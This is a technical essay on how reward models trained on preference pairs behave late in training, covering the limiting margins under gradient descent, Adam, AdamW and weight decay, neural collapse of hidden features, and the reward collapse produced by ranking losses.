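Scores also grow faster with Adam. Under gradient descent, growth slows as the gradient shrinks, but Adam divides the gradient by its recent size and so keeps moving. With a learning rate of 1/√t, the smallest gap grows at least in proportion to √t. At a constant learning rate, sign descent raises the smallest gap by about ηγ per step once the max-norm margin is close to its maximum γ. With η = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 100, that is 0.001 per step, or 10 in 10,000 steps. At this rate, going from a gap of 5 to a gap of 10 takes as long as going from 0 to 5, whereas under gradient descent on a single comparison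 it takes about 150 times as long. The slow logarithmic growth in the earlier tables is therefore a poor guide to the scores of a reward model trained with Adam.

### Adam on small batches

Batch size matters because v averages the squares of the batch gradients. Suppose many comparisons pull equally hard on one weight, 51 percent of them upwards and 49 percent downwards. On the whole training set, the average gradient is 0.02 times a single pull, but Adam divides it by its own size, so the weight moves at full speed. With one comparison per step, each gradient is a full pull up or down. Measured in single pulls, √v stays near 1 while m averages 0.02, so the weight drifts at 2 percent of full speed. With random batches of 100 comparisons, the speed is about 20 percent. A weight that all comparisons pull equally hard in the same direction moves at full speed in all three cases.

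Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, work out the limit for Adam with one example per step and no stability constant. When v has a long memory, a whole pass through the data moves each weight roughly in proportion to its summed gradient divided by the root of the summed squares of the individual gradients. The limiting direction solves

minimise Σ_k M_k w_k² subject to w·z_i ≥ 1 for every comparison i,

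where M_k = √(Σ_i c_i² z_ik²) and z_ik is the difference in feature k for comparison i. This is a Euclidean margin with a separate weighting for each feature. The numbers c_i are the coefficients of the support vectors in the solution, scaled to sum to 1. They determine the weightings M_k and also depend on them, so the limit is a fixed point. The proof assumes that the weights and updates each converge to some direction and that the support vectors are linearly independent.

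The weighting cancels out if all the features in each comparison differ by the same absolute amount, because every M_k is then equal and the limit is the ordinary Euclidean one. Baek and colleagues prove this case separately, without needing a long memory for v, provided the loss goes to zero and the learning rate falls as t^(−a), where 2/3 < a ≤ 1. Their example uses the points (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4). The Euclidean solution is proportional to (19, 13, 11, 5), while (1, 1, 1, 0) attains the largest max-norm margin. In their runs, Adam approached the Euclidean direction when it used one example per step and a max-norm direction when it used all four points at once.

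With one example per step, Adam's limit also depends on the data. On a set where each point had one large feature and three small ones, Adam went to the max-norm solution. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, it reached neither the max-norm nor the Euclidean solution, but ended up closer to the Euclidean one. Raising the batch size from 1 to 2, 5 and then 10 moved the direction steadily towards the max-norm solution. A reward model's batches hold only a small share of its comparisons, so Adam probably does not maximise the max-norm margin there, but no theorem yet covers batches of intermediate size.

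### When the stability constant takes over

The results above set ε to zero, and the limit is different for any fixed positive ε, even one as small as 10⁻⁸. The gradients eventually become so small that ε dominates the denominator. Adam then divides every gradient by the same constant, which makes it gradient descent with momentum, and the limit is the Euclidean maximum margin.

Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show that both predictions hold, but at very different times. They study Adam on the whole training set with a small fixed ε and a learning rate proportional to t^(−a), where 1/3 < a ≤ 1. The updates stop resembling sign descent when the average predicted probability of the opposite choice falls to roughly the size of ε, which for ε = 10⁻⁸ means gaps of about 18. At that point the classifier still has nearly the largest possible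 max-norm margin.

w keeps that margin for a long time because it has already grown to a size of order log(1/ε). Training must move w a comparable distance to turn it noticeably, and the distance it moves now grows only as the logarithm of the summed learning rates. For a below 1, the updates change character after a number of steps that grows like a power of log(1/ε), and w comes close to the Euclidean margin after a number that grows like a power of 1/ε. With a learning rate proportional to 1/t, the updates change character after a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε, and coming close to the Euclidean margin takes a number exponential in such a power.

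Fan and Szepesvári tested this on eight artificial data sets, each with 64 points and 128 features. At the smallest ε they tried, 10⁻¹¹, more than 80 percent of the difference between the two solutions' Euclidean margins still remained when the classifier's updates differed from pure gradient steps by only about 6 percent.

ε therefore hardly matters for a linear head whose training gaps stay below 18, but it may matter sooner when every layer trains. A gradient of length 1 spread evenly over 8 billion parameters has entries of about 10⁻⁵. Once the pulls have fallen a thousandfold, at gaps of 7 or 8, these entries shrink to about 10⁻⁸, which is comparable to ε. Even then, the direction of the weights would change only slowly.

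### Steps so large that the loss oscillates

Deep networks often train with step sizes at which the loss fluctuates in the short run but falls in the long run. This regime is called the edge of stability. Plain gradient descent still converges to the same limit in this regime if the support vectors span the data and all have positive coefficients.

The proof in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* splits w into a component along the maximum-margin direction and a component perpendicular to it. No perpendicular direction orders all the support vectors correctly, so whenever the perpendicular component grows, the gradient from some comparison pushes it back. Under the logistic loss, each comparison's gradient is no larger than its feature difference, so any overshoot is bounded. As the component along the maximum-margin direction grows like log t, all the gradients shrink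 and the oscillation dies out.

The gradient of the exponential loss is unbounded, unlike that of the logistic loss. For example, the comparisons (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1) have the maximum-margin direction (1, 0). With a step size of 4 and starting weights (0, 1), the second weight goes from 1 to −0.85 and then to 0.74 under the logistic loss. Under the exponential loss, it goes from 1 to −8.4 and then to about 11,000, and it keeps growing in magnitude while alternating in sign. The two losses have the same limit at small steps, so the logistic loss is the safer choice for a real run. However, the theorem's guarantees are weak for large steps, because their constants can grow exponentially with the ratio of step size to margin.

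### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training. In its classical form, it adds the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. The logistic loss can't fall below zero and the penalty grows without limit as w grows, so for any fixed λ > 0 the total is smallest at a finite w, even on separable data. For a linear head this w is unique, so every optimizer that reaches it gives the same scores.

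For one comparison with a feature difference of length 1, the best score gap g under a weight decay penalty of strength λ satisfies 1/(1 + exp(g)) = λg. The solution is 3.4 for λ = 0.01, 7.2 for λ = 0.0001 and 11.4 for λ = 0.000001. Making the penalty 100 times weaker adds about 4 to the gap, which is similar to the effect of running gradient descent 100 times longer.

Saharon Rosset, Ji Zhu and Trevor Hastie showed in 2004 that the direction of the penalised solution converges to the maximum-margin direction as the penalty strength λ goes to zero. To see why, let R be the length of the penalised solution, m its margin, γ the maximum margin and n the number of comparisons. The penalised solution has the lowest loss of all vectors of length R. Its loss is at least roughly exp(−Rm), since one comparison has a gap of only Rm. The maximum-margin vector of the same length has a loss of at most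 n exp(−Rγ). The penalised solution can't have a higher loss than that, so γ − m is at most about (log n)/R, which goes to zero as R grows.

That bound also indicates how weak the penalty must be. With 100,000 comparisons, log n is 11.5, so the bound guarantees a margin within 10 percent of the maximum only when Rγ reaches about 115. Gaps of that size are much larger than is useful. With an ordinary fixed penalty, many comparisons besides the support vectors still influence the solution.

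AdamW leaves the weight decay penalty out of the gradient and instead shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step. Zhang and colleagues report a 2024 result by Xie and Li that AdamW, if it converges, converges to a KKT point of minimising the loss under a limit on the max norm of the weights. The limit is 1/λ, because a weight w that Adam increases by the full η at each step also loses ηλw, so it stops growing at w = 1/λ. For a linear head the problem is convex, so a KKT point is a global minimum. As λ goes to zero, the argument from the previous paragraphs leads to the max-norm margin instead of the Euclidean one.

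Weight decay guarantees finite scores in theory, but typical amounts barely slow their growth during fine-tuning. A weight takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps to approach this limit, which is 10 million steps with a learning rate η of 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay λ of 0.01. Over a run of 10,000 steps, weight decay at this setting shrinks a weight by about 0.1 percent in total.

### Deep networks

Most theory for deep networks concerns homogeneous ones, in which multiplying all the parameters θ by c multiplies the output by c^L, where L is usually the number of layers. According to Vardi, networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) qualify if they have no skip connections and no bias terms except perhaps in the first hidden layer. They can include convolutional layers. In a homogeneous reward model, the gap between two scores scales the same way as the scores, so the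 theory applies to comparisons.

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved the central theorem in 2020. Suppose gradient descent with small enough steps reaches a loss so low that every training example must be in the right order. From then on the loss goes to zero, the parameters grow without limit, and the margin, here the smallest gap divided by ‖θ‖^L, rises almost steadily. Any direction that the parameters approach is a KKT point of the problem

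minimise ‖θ‖² subject to a gap of at least 1 for every comparison.

Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky proved in the same year that for nearly all such networks in practical use the direction does converge.

A point that satisfies the KKT conditions is guaranteed to be the best solution for a linear head, but in a deep network it may not even be better than its neighbours. For example, suppose the comparison is again z = (3, 1), the weight on quality is a product ab, and the weight on style is a product cd. This is a linear network with two layers and separate paths, and the gap is 3ab + cd. The parameters a = b = 0 and c = d = 1 satisfy the KKT conditions with a squared length of 2, although they give quality no weight. The best solution has a = b = 0.58 and c = d = 0, with a squared length of 0.67. If a and b start at exactly zero, gradient descent never changes them, because the slope for a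 is proportional to b and vice versa, so training ends at the worse solution.

The best solution in this example puts all its weight on quality, whereas the Euclidean solution for a single layer also puts some on style. So the architecture can change the effective norm, as the optimizer can. Vardi reports that linear networks with k layers of separate paths favour sparse solutions, while fully connected linear networks keep the Euclidean limit. The starting weights also matter in a finite run. If they are large and training stops at a fixed small loss, the separate-path network behaves as if it maximised the Euclidean margin. A fine-tuned reward model starts from large pretrained weights, so this case may describe it better than the infinite-training limit does.

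Depth has little effect on how fast the scores grow. Cai, Zhou and colleagues prove in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) that the length of θ grows as (log t)^(1/L). The scores scale as the L-th power of that length, so they still grow as log t.

### Adam in a deep network

Depth matters more for Adam. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) study Adam on homogeneous networks with a learning rate proportional to t^α. If α is below 1/L − 1, the limit is a KKT point for the max-norm margin. If α is above 1/L − 1/2, Adam does not maximise the margin in any fixed norm, and the limiting direction depends on the starting weights. For α between these two values, they prove the max-norm result only when the gradient settles in a direction with no zero entries.

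For a linear head, L = 1, so every decaying learning rate leads to the max norm, and a constant learning rate falls between the two thresholds. For a network with L = 32, even a learning rate that decays as t^(−0.4) is above the upper threshold.

Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, can shrink by at most a factor of β₂ per step. In a deep network, small changes in many layers multiply, so the loss and the gradients can fall very quickly. If the squared gradients shrink faster than v can, v consists mostly of old squared gradients, and the relative step sizes of different weights stay at the ratios set early in training. Adam then becomes gradient descent with a fixed scale for each weight, and it maximises a Euclidean margin weighted by those scales.

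The slow decay of v also limits how fast the scores grow. Gronich and Vardi prove that when α is above 1/L − 1, the logarithm of the loss falls by about −(log β₂)/2 per step in the long run. For β₂ = 0.999 this is 0.0005, so the smallest gap grows by about 1 every 2,000 steps, almost regardless of the learning rate.

Experiments tested the theory on three-layer networks that sorted 1,024 images of handwritten digits into even and odd. With ε = 0 and training down to a loss of 10⁻²⁰, the loss fell at the predicted rate, and the fastest-decaying learning rate gave the largest max-norm margin. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and ordinary starting weights, the margins were similar for most of training, and the Euclidean margin rose only late in the run.

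The four main results on Adam make different assumptions:

| Result | Network | Examples per step | Stability constant | Learning rate | What the limit maximises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Linear | All | 0 | Falls to zero, infinite sum | Max-norm margin |
| Baek and colleagues | Linear | One | 0 | Falls to zero, infinite sum | Euclidean margin with data-dependent weights |
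| Fan and Szepesvári | Linear | All | Small and fixed | t^(−a), 1/3 < a ≤ 1 | Max-norm margin at first, Euclidean much later |
| Gronich and Vardi | Homogeneous | All | 0 | t^α, α > 1/L − 1/2 | Euclidean margin with history-dependent weights |

Some of these assumptions suit reward models. The loss is logistic, the data are usually separable for a large network, and ε is negligible in a short run. The result on single examples probably best fits a frozen language model with a trained head, because real batches are small relative to the data. None of the four covers small batches in a deep network, and fine-tuning usually ends after a few thousand steps with a learning rate near zero. It is therefore much safer to predict that a reward model's score gaps will grow than to predict a limiting direction.

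### What transformers add

Reward models are transformers, which are not homogeneous because they have skip connections, normalisation layers, softmax attention and sometimes bias terms. Cai and colleagues extend the theorem of Lyu and Li to networks that are only approximately homogeneous. Their result covers bias terms, skip connections, smooth activations such as GELU, and two variants of attention without the softmax. It requires an exponential loss, which must first fall below a threshold that is stricter the further the network is from homogeneous. The margin then rises almost steadily and the parameters converge in direction. If the network is also smooth enough, the limit satisfies the KKT conditions for a simplified network, which keeps only the terms that grow fastest when all the parameters are scaled up.

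Skip connections and the bias terms in later layers drop out of the simplified network because their contributions grow more slowly than the product of all the layers. The limit thus describes weights so large that the skip connections no longer matter. A fine-tuned model, whose weights stay close to their pretrained values, is far from that state.

The theorem does not cover normalisation layers or softmax attention. A normalisation layer rescales its input to a standard size, so doubling the weights just before it leaves its output unchanged. Cai and colleagues expect their approach to generalise to such layers but leave this to future work.

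Many transformers normalise the last hidden vector before passing it to the head, which fixes the vector's length apart from a trainable scale. The score gap between two responses is then at most the length of the head's weight vector times the distance between their hidden vectors. For a given scale, this distance is bounded, so the layers below can widen the gap only so far by changing the vectors' directions. Beyond that, the gap can grow only if the head's weights or the scale grow.

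## What happens to the hidden features late in training?

The maximum-margin theorem assumes that only the head is trained and that the features, the vectors the last hidden layer passes to the head, stay fixed. When every layer is trained, training can also lower the loss by changing the features. In image classifiers trained long after they reach zero training error, the features settle into a very regular arrangement called neural collapse. The same mathematics applied to preference pairs predicts that a reward model's features gather at only two points, but nobody seems to have checked this in a real reward model.

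### Neural collapse in image classifiers

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers of three standard architectures on seven datasets, from handwritten digits (MNIST) to photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). Every class in a dataset had the same number of training images. Training ran for 350 epochs, or 300 on ImageNet, with stochastic gradient descent and weight decay. The terminal phase begins when the training error reaches zero, but because the datasets contain a few wrong labels, the researchers counted it from 99.9 percent training accuracy, or 99.6 percent on ImageNet.

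Four properties developed together, and the measure of each kept falling well into the terminal phase:

| Property | What happens | What falls towards zero |
|---|---|---|
| Variability collapse | The features of each class gather at the class mean | Variation within classes relative to variation between class means |
| Simplex arrangement | The class means end up equally far from the overall mean, with the same angle between any two | Spread of the lengths, and distance of the cosines from −1/(C−1) for C classes |
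| Self-duality | Each class's weight vector points towards its class mean | Squared distance between weight vectors and class means after rescaling |
| Nearest class mean | The network picks the class whose mean is closest to the features of the input | Share of test images on which it picks a different class |

The simplex is the most spread-out arrangement with equal lengths and angles. Two class means lie opposite each other, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. Papyan and colleagues prove that the last two properties follow from the first two if the head is the maximum-margin solution for the collapsed features, which gradient descent approaches when training a linear head.

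Test accuracy rose during the terminal phase in 18 of the 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, and the median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. It fell in the other three, by 2.7 points in the worst case, a DenseNet on ImageNet. The gains are hard to attribute to collapse because the learning rate dropped tenfold at two points in each run, which can raise accuracy by itself. The learning rate was also chosen for each combination to give the best test result in the last epoch, which favours runs that end well.

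### Why the symmetric arrangement is optimal

A large network can place the features of its training inputs almost anywhere. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) therefore leaves out all the layers below the head and treats the feature vector of each training input as a free variable. This unconstrained features model has no features for inputs outside the training set, so it can explain how the training features are arranged but not the test accuracy.

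The loss has no minimum unless the features and weights are limited in size. Suppose there are K classes with equally many examples, the class weight vectors w_k have an average squared length of at most W², and the features h have an average squared length of at most H². Three steps then give a lower bound on the cross-entropy.

1. For an input of class k, the loss is log(1 + Σ exp(−(w_k − w_j)·h)), where the sum runs over the K − 1 other classes j. The exponential function is convex, so replacing these K − 1 gaps with their average ḡ can only lower the loss, to log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−ḡ)).
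2. This expression is also convex in ḡ, so replacing each input's ḡ with the average over all inputs can only lower the mean loss further.
3. That overall average is K/(K − 1) times the average of (w_k − w̄)·h, where w̄ is the mean of the weight vectors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most K·W·H/(K − 1).

The mean loss is therefore at least log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−K·W·H/(K − 1))). Step 3 holds with equality only if the weight vectors sum to zero and every feature is the same positive multiple of its class's weight vector. Steps 1 and 2 hold with equality only if every input has the same gap to every wrong class, which forces the weight vectors to have equal lengths and equal angles between them. These conditions describe a simplex with no variation within classes, so all four properties hold.

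In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) prove the same result with weight decay on the head and features instead of fixed limits. They also show that the loss has no other local minima when there are more feature dimensions than classes, so any optimizer that can leave a saddle point should reach the simplex. In their experiments, a ResNet18 collapsed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under stochastic gradient descent, Adam and the second-order method LBFGS. The choice of optimizer therefore seems to affect the arrangement of trained features less than it affects the direction of a head trained on fixed features.

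*CÆNL* (2026) cites a later result that when a model has several free layers, arrangements of lower rank, which occupy fewer dimensions, can have a lower loss than the simplex. This should not matter for preference pairs, because their optimum already lies on a single line.

### Preference pairs gather at two points

The following result is a derivation from the unconstrained features model, not an observation about trained networks. Take N comparisons in which no response appears twice. Let p_i and r_i be the features of the preferred and rejected responses in comparison i. Let the head w have a length of at most A, and let the 2N feature vectors have an average squared length of at most B². If ḡ is the average score gap, two inequalities settle the matter:

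mean loss ≥ log(1 + exp(−ḡ)), because the logistic loss is convex;

ḡ = average of (w·p_i − w·r_i) ≤ A × average of (‖p_i‖ + ‖r_i‖) ≤ 2AB.

The mean loss is therefore at least log(1 + exp(−2AB)). For a given direction of w, it reaches this value only when the head has its full length A, every p_i equals B·w/‖w‖ and every r_i equals −B·w/‖w‖. Every preferred response then has the score AB and every rejected response has the score −AB. All pairs have the same gap, and the features contain no information about the prompt, the topic or the strength of the preference.

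The logistic loss alone does not fix the level of each prompt's scores, but the norm limit does. For a given gap between the two features, their total squared length is smallest when they lie equally far from zero on opposite sides. Scores for different prompts then share a common zero, but each score takes one of only two values.

Penalties lead to the same arrangement as limits, because the two points are the best choice at whatever lengths the penalised solution has. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on the head and μ/2 times the average squared length of the features, the common gap g satisfies

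1/(1 + exp(g)) = √(λμ)/2,

provided √(λμ) is below 1. If √(λμ) is 0.01, the gap is 5.3 and the predicted probability is 99.5 percent for every pair, including pairs on which people would split 70 to 30.

The derivation assumes that each response appears in only one pair. A response that wins one comparison and loses another cannot be at both points. The responses in a ranked list spread over several points along w, and these positions are the same for every prompt with a list of that length. The derivation also assumes that the network can move each feature vector independently. Two responses that differ by a single word would have to be at opposite ends of the line, even though the same parameters compute both vectors.

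Weight decay also shrinks weights much less in reward-model training than in the image experiments. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 images, a starting learning rate of 0.05 and the schedule of Papyan and colleagues, weight decay alone would shrink a weight by about 70 percent over the whole run. In the 10,000-step fine-tuning run considered earlier, it would shrink a weight by 0.1 percent. The norm limits that produce the two points are therefore very weak in practice.

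The closest published theorem concerns ordinal regression, which predicts ordered grades, such as one to five stars, from a single score and a set of thresholds. *Neural Collapse in Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression* (2025) applies the unconstrained features model to this task and shows that the features of each grade collapse to one point, with the points lying on the line of the output weights in the order of the grades. Inputs with the same grade naturally end up together because grades are absolute labels. With preference labels, which compare only two responses to one prompt, the common positions come entirely from the norm limit.

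Networks trained on numerical targets also show a form of collapse, according to *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024). Their collapsed features still vary continuously with the targets, as *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) describes. The features of a reward model trained to predict average human ratings could therefore collapse onto a line and the model would still give graded scores, because its targets differ from response to response. When a reward model is trained on separate pairs of responses with one label each, every pair has the same target, which is an infinite gap between the two scores.

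### What measurements in language models show

Pretraining a language model is also a classification task, with one class for each possible next token. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) list four conditions under which neural collapse normally appears and point out that pretraining meets none of them. Reward models trained on separate pairs meet the first two.

| Condition | Image classifiers | Language models in *Linguistic Collapse* | Reward models |
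|---|---|---|---|
| At most one more class than feature dimensions | Yes | No: 29,233 classes, 64 to 1,024 dimensions | Yes: two roles, preferred and rejected |
| Equally many examples per class | Yes | No: some tokens are far more common | Yes: one of each per pair |
| Similar inputs have the same label | Mostly | No: different tokens can follow one context | Often not, because labels are noisy |
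| Training far beyond zero error | Yes: 300 to 350 epochs | No: at most 10 epochs | Rarely: usually 1 epoch |

Each missing condition weakens the collapse. With too many classes, the class means cannot all be equally far apart. With unbalanced data, common classes contribute more to the loss, and the best arrangement is no longer symmetric. Ambiguous contexts rule out full collapse because one feature vector cannot equal two class means. For example, more than half of the training stories in *Linguistic Collapse* begin with "Once upon a time", and only about three-quarters of those continue with a comma. Training for only a few epochs leaves the training error far from zero.

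Wu and Papyan trained 230 models of 3.4 to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of simple children's stories. As models got larger and trained longer, the measured variation within classes fell, the class means spread more evenly over a sphere, and the models' predictions matched the nearest-mean rule more often. Stronger weight decay increased these effects. The weight vectors did not align with the class means.

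The reported fall in variation within classes may be partly an artefact of the measure, which divides the variance by the fourth power of the distance between class means instead of the square. Doubling the length of every feature vector cuts this measure to a quarter without changing their arrangement. The class means did grow longer in wider models and with more training. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) found that the same extra factor had produced a false trend with model size in an earlier version of the paper.

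Abrahao instead divided the total variance of the features into shares, which do not depend on the features' length. In 14 pretrained models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, differences between contexts with the same next token accounted for 79 to 91 percent of the variance, apart from one abnormal model at 69 percent. This share did not consistently shrink with model size. The features also did not gradually approach collapse during the pretraining of the Pythia models. The share due to differences between broad categories of tokens peaked at 15 to 21 percent within the first thousand steps, fell to 5 to 7 percent, and then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes.

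Predicting text requires much of this variation. For two tokens a and b in the same category, Abrahao proves that

D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R².

Here D is the variance of the features over the contexts in which one of the two tokens comes next, q is the average predicted probability of a, I is the information that the context gives about which of the two comes next, and R is an upper limit on the distance between the two tokens' output weight vectors. If all these contexts had the same features, the network would predict the same odds for a and b in all of them. A stricter form of the bound, for the variance of the difference between the two tokens' outputs, held for all 286 token pairs tested. That variance was typically 21 times the minimum the bound requires, so the bound explains only a small part of the spread.

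The logistic loss on separate pairs sets no such minimum. At the two-point optimum, features need only distinguish preferred from rejected responses. However, a reward model starts from a pretrained language model, whose features vary mostly across contexts, and a single epoch leaves little time to remove that variation. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a commercial language model, describes reward models that performed far worse after a second epoch on the same data, which is a reason to stop after one.

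Abrahao also shows that one common type of evidence for the simplex is worthless. K vectors measured from their own mean sum to zero, so expanding the squared length of the sum gives

0 = Σ‖v_k‖² + Σ v_j·v_k,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs with j ≠ k. If the lengths are equal, the average cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1) for every possible arrangement. Only the spread of the individual cosines can reveal a simplex. Papyan and colleagues measured that spread, so the objection does not affect their result.

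### Features under pairwise and ranking losses

The closest measurements under preference losses come from policies. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained language models directly on pairs and ranked lists of responses, mostly using a response's average log-probability per token as its score. The features of preferred and rejected responses shifted almost in parallel, with cosines of 0.83 to 0.996 between the two average shifts, whereas at the two-point optimum these features lie in opposite directions.

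Li and colleagues added the shared shift to the original model's hidden vectors to measure its effect on the scores. In four runs, it lowered both scores by 15 to 65 nats per token (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms) but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7, so a loss that depends only on the gap does little to prevent the shift. In most of the base models they tested, the shift eventually made the policy repeat one token or variants of one word.

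The norm limits explain the difference from the derivation. A shared component makes the features longer without widening any gap, so the optimum excludes it, but weak limits barely restrain it. A control model trained without the ranking term also developed a shared shift, so the ranking loss is not the only cause. The result may not carry over to reward models, because a policy has an output for every token and a reward model has only one. But a reward model has a similar freedom, because shifting the features of all responses equally along w leaves the loss unchanged.

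No published study appears to have measured the four properties of neural collapse in a reward model. Researchers have measured how much the lengths of a reward model's hidden vectors vary, but this does not determine whether the vectors gather at two points. One could test this directly by training a reward model for many epochs and dividing the spread of the preferred responses' features by the distance between the preferred and rejected means. If the derivation describes real training, this ratio should fall towards zero, and the midpoint of each pair's two feature vectors should become the same for every prompt.

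### Does collapse help on new data?

Papyan and colleagues present better test accuracy as a benefit of collapse. *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The smallest gap keeps growing after the training error reaches zero, and the paper's upper bound on the test error shrinks as the gaps between classes grow. But the bound assumes that all gaps stay below a fixed number, while the loss approaches zero only if the gaps grow without limit. The explanation therefore works only if the gaps grow relative to the size of the weights, since larger scores alone don't improve accuracy.

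Some evidence also comes from language models. Wu and Papyan compared 21 models with the same architecture and settings that differed only in their random seeds. Agreement with the nearest-mean rule accounted for 49 percent of the variation in validation loss, and variation within classes for 19 percent. The models were all small and trained for only one epoch. The correlation also doesn't show causation, since a run that happens to learn more may both predict better and have tighter classes.

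Collapse does not guarantee good predictions. Zhu and colleagues found it in networks trained on random labels, which contain nothing to learn. Gao and colleagues trained networks that all collapsed and fitted every training label, but whose simplexes differed in their rotation or in which class occupied which corner. The networks' test accuracies differed widely. *CÆNL* also cites work in which networks collapsed but generalised poorly when the data contained little signal.

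The effect of collapse on transfer depends on which distinctions the new task needs. According to Gao and colleagues, Tomer Galanti and colleagues argued theoretically that collapse helps a network handle classes it has never seen. If the features of many known classes form tight clusters, those of a new class may too, and a few examples are then enough to locate its centre. But full collapse removes the differences within each class. If all pictures of dogs have the same features, no new head on those features can tell breeds apart.

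A reward model at the two-point optimum would keep only one distinction, so developers could not, for instance, reuse its features to score accuracy and tone separately. The optimum also does not show how well the model orders new responses, because correct and mistaken labels produce the same two points. In the earlier example of 1,000 contested pairs, the 300 responses that only a minority would choose would sit at the same point as the 700 that most people prefer. The score of a new response would depend on how the layers below the head produce these features, which the unconstrained features model leaves out.

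## Why can a ranking loss give every prompt the same spread of scores?

If a network could place the features of every response freely, the logistic loss on separate pairs would give all preferred responses one score and all rejected responses another. Ranked lists have a similar optimum, where a response's score depends only on its place in the list, so five answers to "what is the capital city of New Zealand" get the same five scores as five short stories about a best friend. Song, Cai and colleagues, who use these two prompts as examples, named this effect reward collapse in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023). They argue that answers about the capital should score either high or low, while the stories should get a continuous range of scores.

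### One best set of scores for each list length

Song and colleagues describe a ranking loss by its utility U, which training maximises. If a list has n responses with scores r_1, …, r_n from best to worst, its total utility is

S = Σ U(r_i − r_j), summed over all pairs with i < j.

With the log-sigmoid utility, U(x) = −log(1 + exp(−x)), maximising S is the same as minimising the logistic loss over all pairs in the list. The analysis restricts every score to between 0 and 1.

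A large enough network can set the scores of each list independently, so the total over all prompts is highest when S is highest for each prompt. S depends only on the score at each place in the ranked list. If S has only one maximiser, every list of n responses therefore ends up with the same n scores, assigned in the order the annotator ranked the responses.

The maximiser is unique if U is increasing and its slope falls by at least a fixed amount μ > 0 per unit of gap (strong concavity). The log-sigmoid meets this condition between 0 and 1, where its slope falls from 0.5 to 0.27. As lists get longer, the distribution of the best scores also converges to a single limit.

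To see why, suppose that two different sets of scores both maximise S. Each must have r_1 = 1 and r_n = 0, because moving the top score up or the bottom score down widens some gaps and narrows none. The two sets must therefore disagree about at least one gap. Now average the two scores at each place. The averages are still in order and between 0 and 1, and strong concavity gives, for every pair,

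U(average of the two gaps) ≥ average of the two utilities + (μ/8) × (difference between the two gaps)².

Summed over all pairs, the averaged scores have a higher S than either supposed maximiser, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for distributions of scores, because the advantage per pair doesn't shrink as the list gets longer.

The linear utility U(x) = x has a constant slope, so it fails the condition. For five responses, S = 4r_1 + 2r_2 − 2r_4 − 4r_5. S is largest when the top two responses score 1 and the bottom two score 0, and the middle score doesn't affect it.

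### How the utility shapes the spread

The scores behave like particles that repel each other between two walls, with a force equal to the slope U′ at the distance between them. Each score settles either at a wall or where the pushes from the scores below and above it balance. With U(x) = −1/x, the force is 1/x², as between electric charges, and the scores in a long list spread out evenly.

Song and colleagues derive the limiting distribution of scores for two families of utilities. For U(x) = x^γ with γ between 0 and 1, the scores of a long list follow a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to (1 − γ)/2. For U(x) = −x^(−γ) with γ above 0 and at most 1, both parameters are (1 + γ)/2. For U(x) = log x, which corresponds to γ = 0, both are 1/2. When both parameters equal a, the Beta density is proportional to (x(1 − x))^(a−1), which is uniform at a = 1 and concentrates near 0 and 1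 as a falls below 1.

The table gives the best scores for five responses, calculated from the balance of forces, and the limits for long lists. The log-sigmoid figures in the last two columns come from a numerical solution.

| Utility | Best scores for five responses | Limit for long lists | Share of scores below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1, 1, any, 0, 0 | Half at 0, half at 1 | 50% |
| √x | 1, 0.93, 0.5, 0.07, 0 | Beta(1/4, 1/4) | 31% |
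| log x | 1, 0.83, 0.5, 0.17, 0 | Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 20% |
| −1/x | 1, 0.77, 0.5, 0.23, 0 | Uniform | 10% |
| Log-sigmoid of x | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | About 38% at each end, the rest nearly even | 41% |
| Log-sigmoid of 4x | 1, 0.82, 0.5, 0.18, 0 | About 20% at each end, the rest spread between | 26% |

With the log-sigmoid, a fixed share of a long list ends up at exactly 0 and exactly 1. Suppose that the responses in the first i − 1 places already score 1, and consider raising the score of the next response. This widens the gaps to the n − i responses below, and each of them adds at least U′(1) per unit of score. It also narrows the i − 1 gaps above, each at a cost of at most U′(0). Raising the score therefore increases S whenever

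(n − i) U′(1) > (i − 1) U′(0).

In a long ranked list, at least a share U′(1)/(U′(0) + U′(1)) of the responses, counting from the top, reach a score of 1, and by symmetry at least the same share, counting from the bottom, fall to 0.

For the plain log-sigmoid, U′(0) is 0.5 and U′(1) is 0.269, so at least 35 percent of the responses in a long list end up tied at each end of the score range. Together, the two ends hold well over two-thirds of the list, even though annotators ranked every response above or below every other. If we multiply every gap by 4 first, U′(0) becomes 4 × 0.5 and U′(1) becomes 4 × 0.018, which lowers the bound to 3.5 percent at each end. This second bound is loose, since the true share is about 20 percent.

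### Equal spacing when scores have no limits

Standard reward heads don't limit scores to a fixed range. Without limits, no finite scores minimize the logistic loss on a consistent ranking, and the log-sigmoid is no longer strongly concave because its slope flattens towards zero. The maximum-margin theorem still gives the shape that the scores approach.

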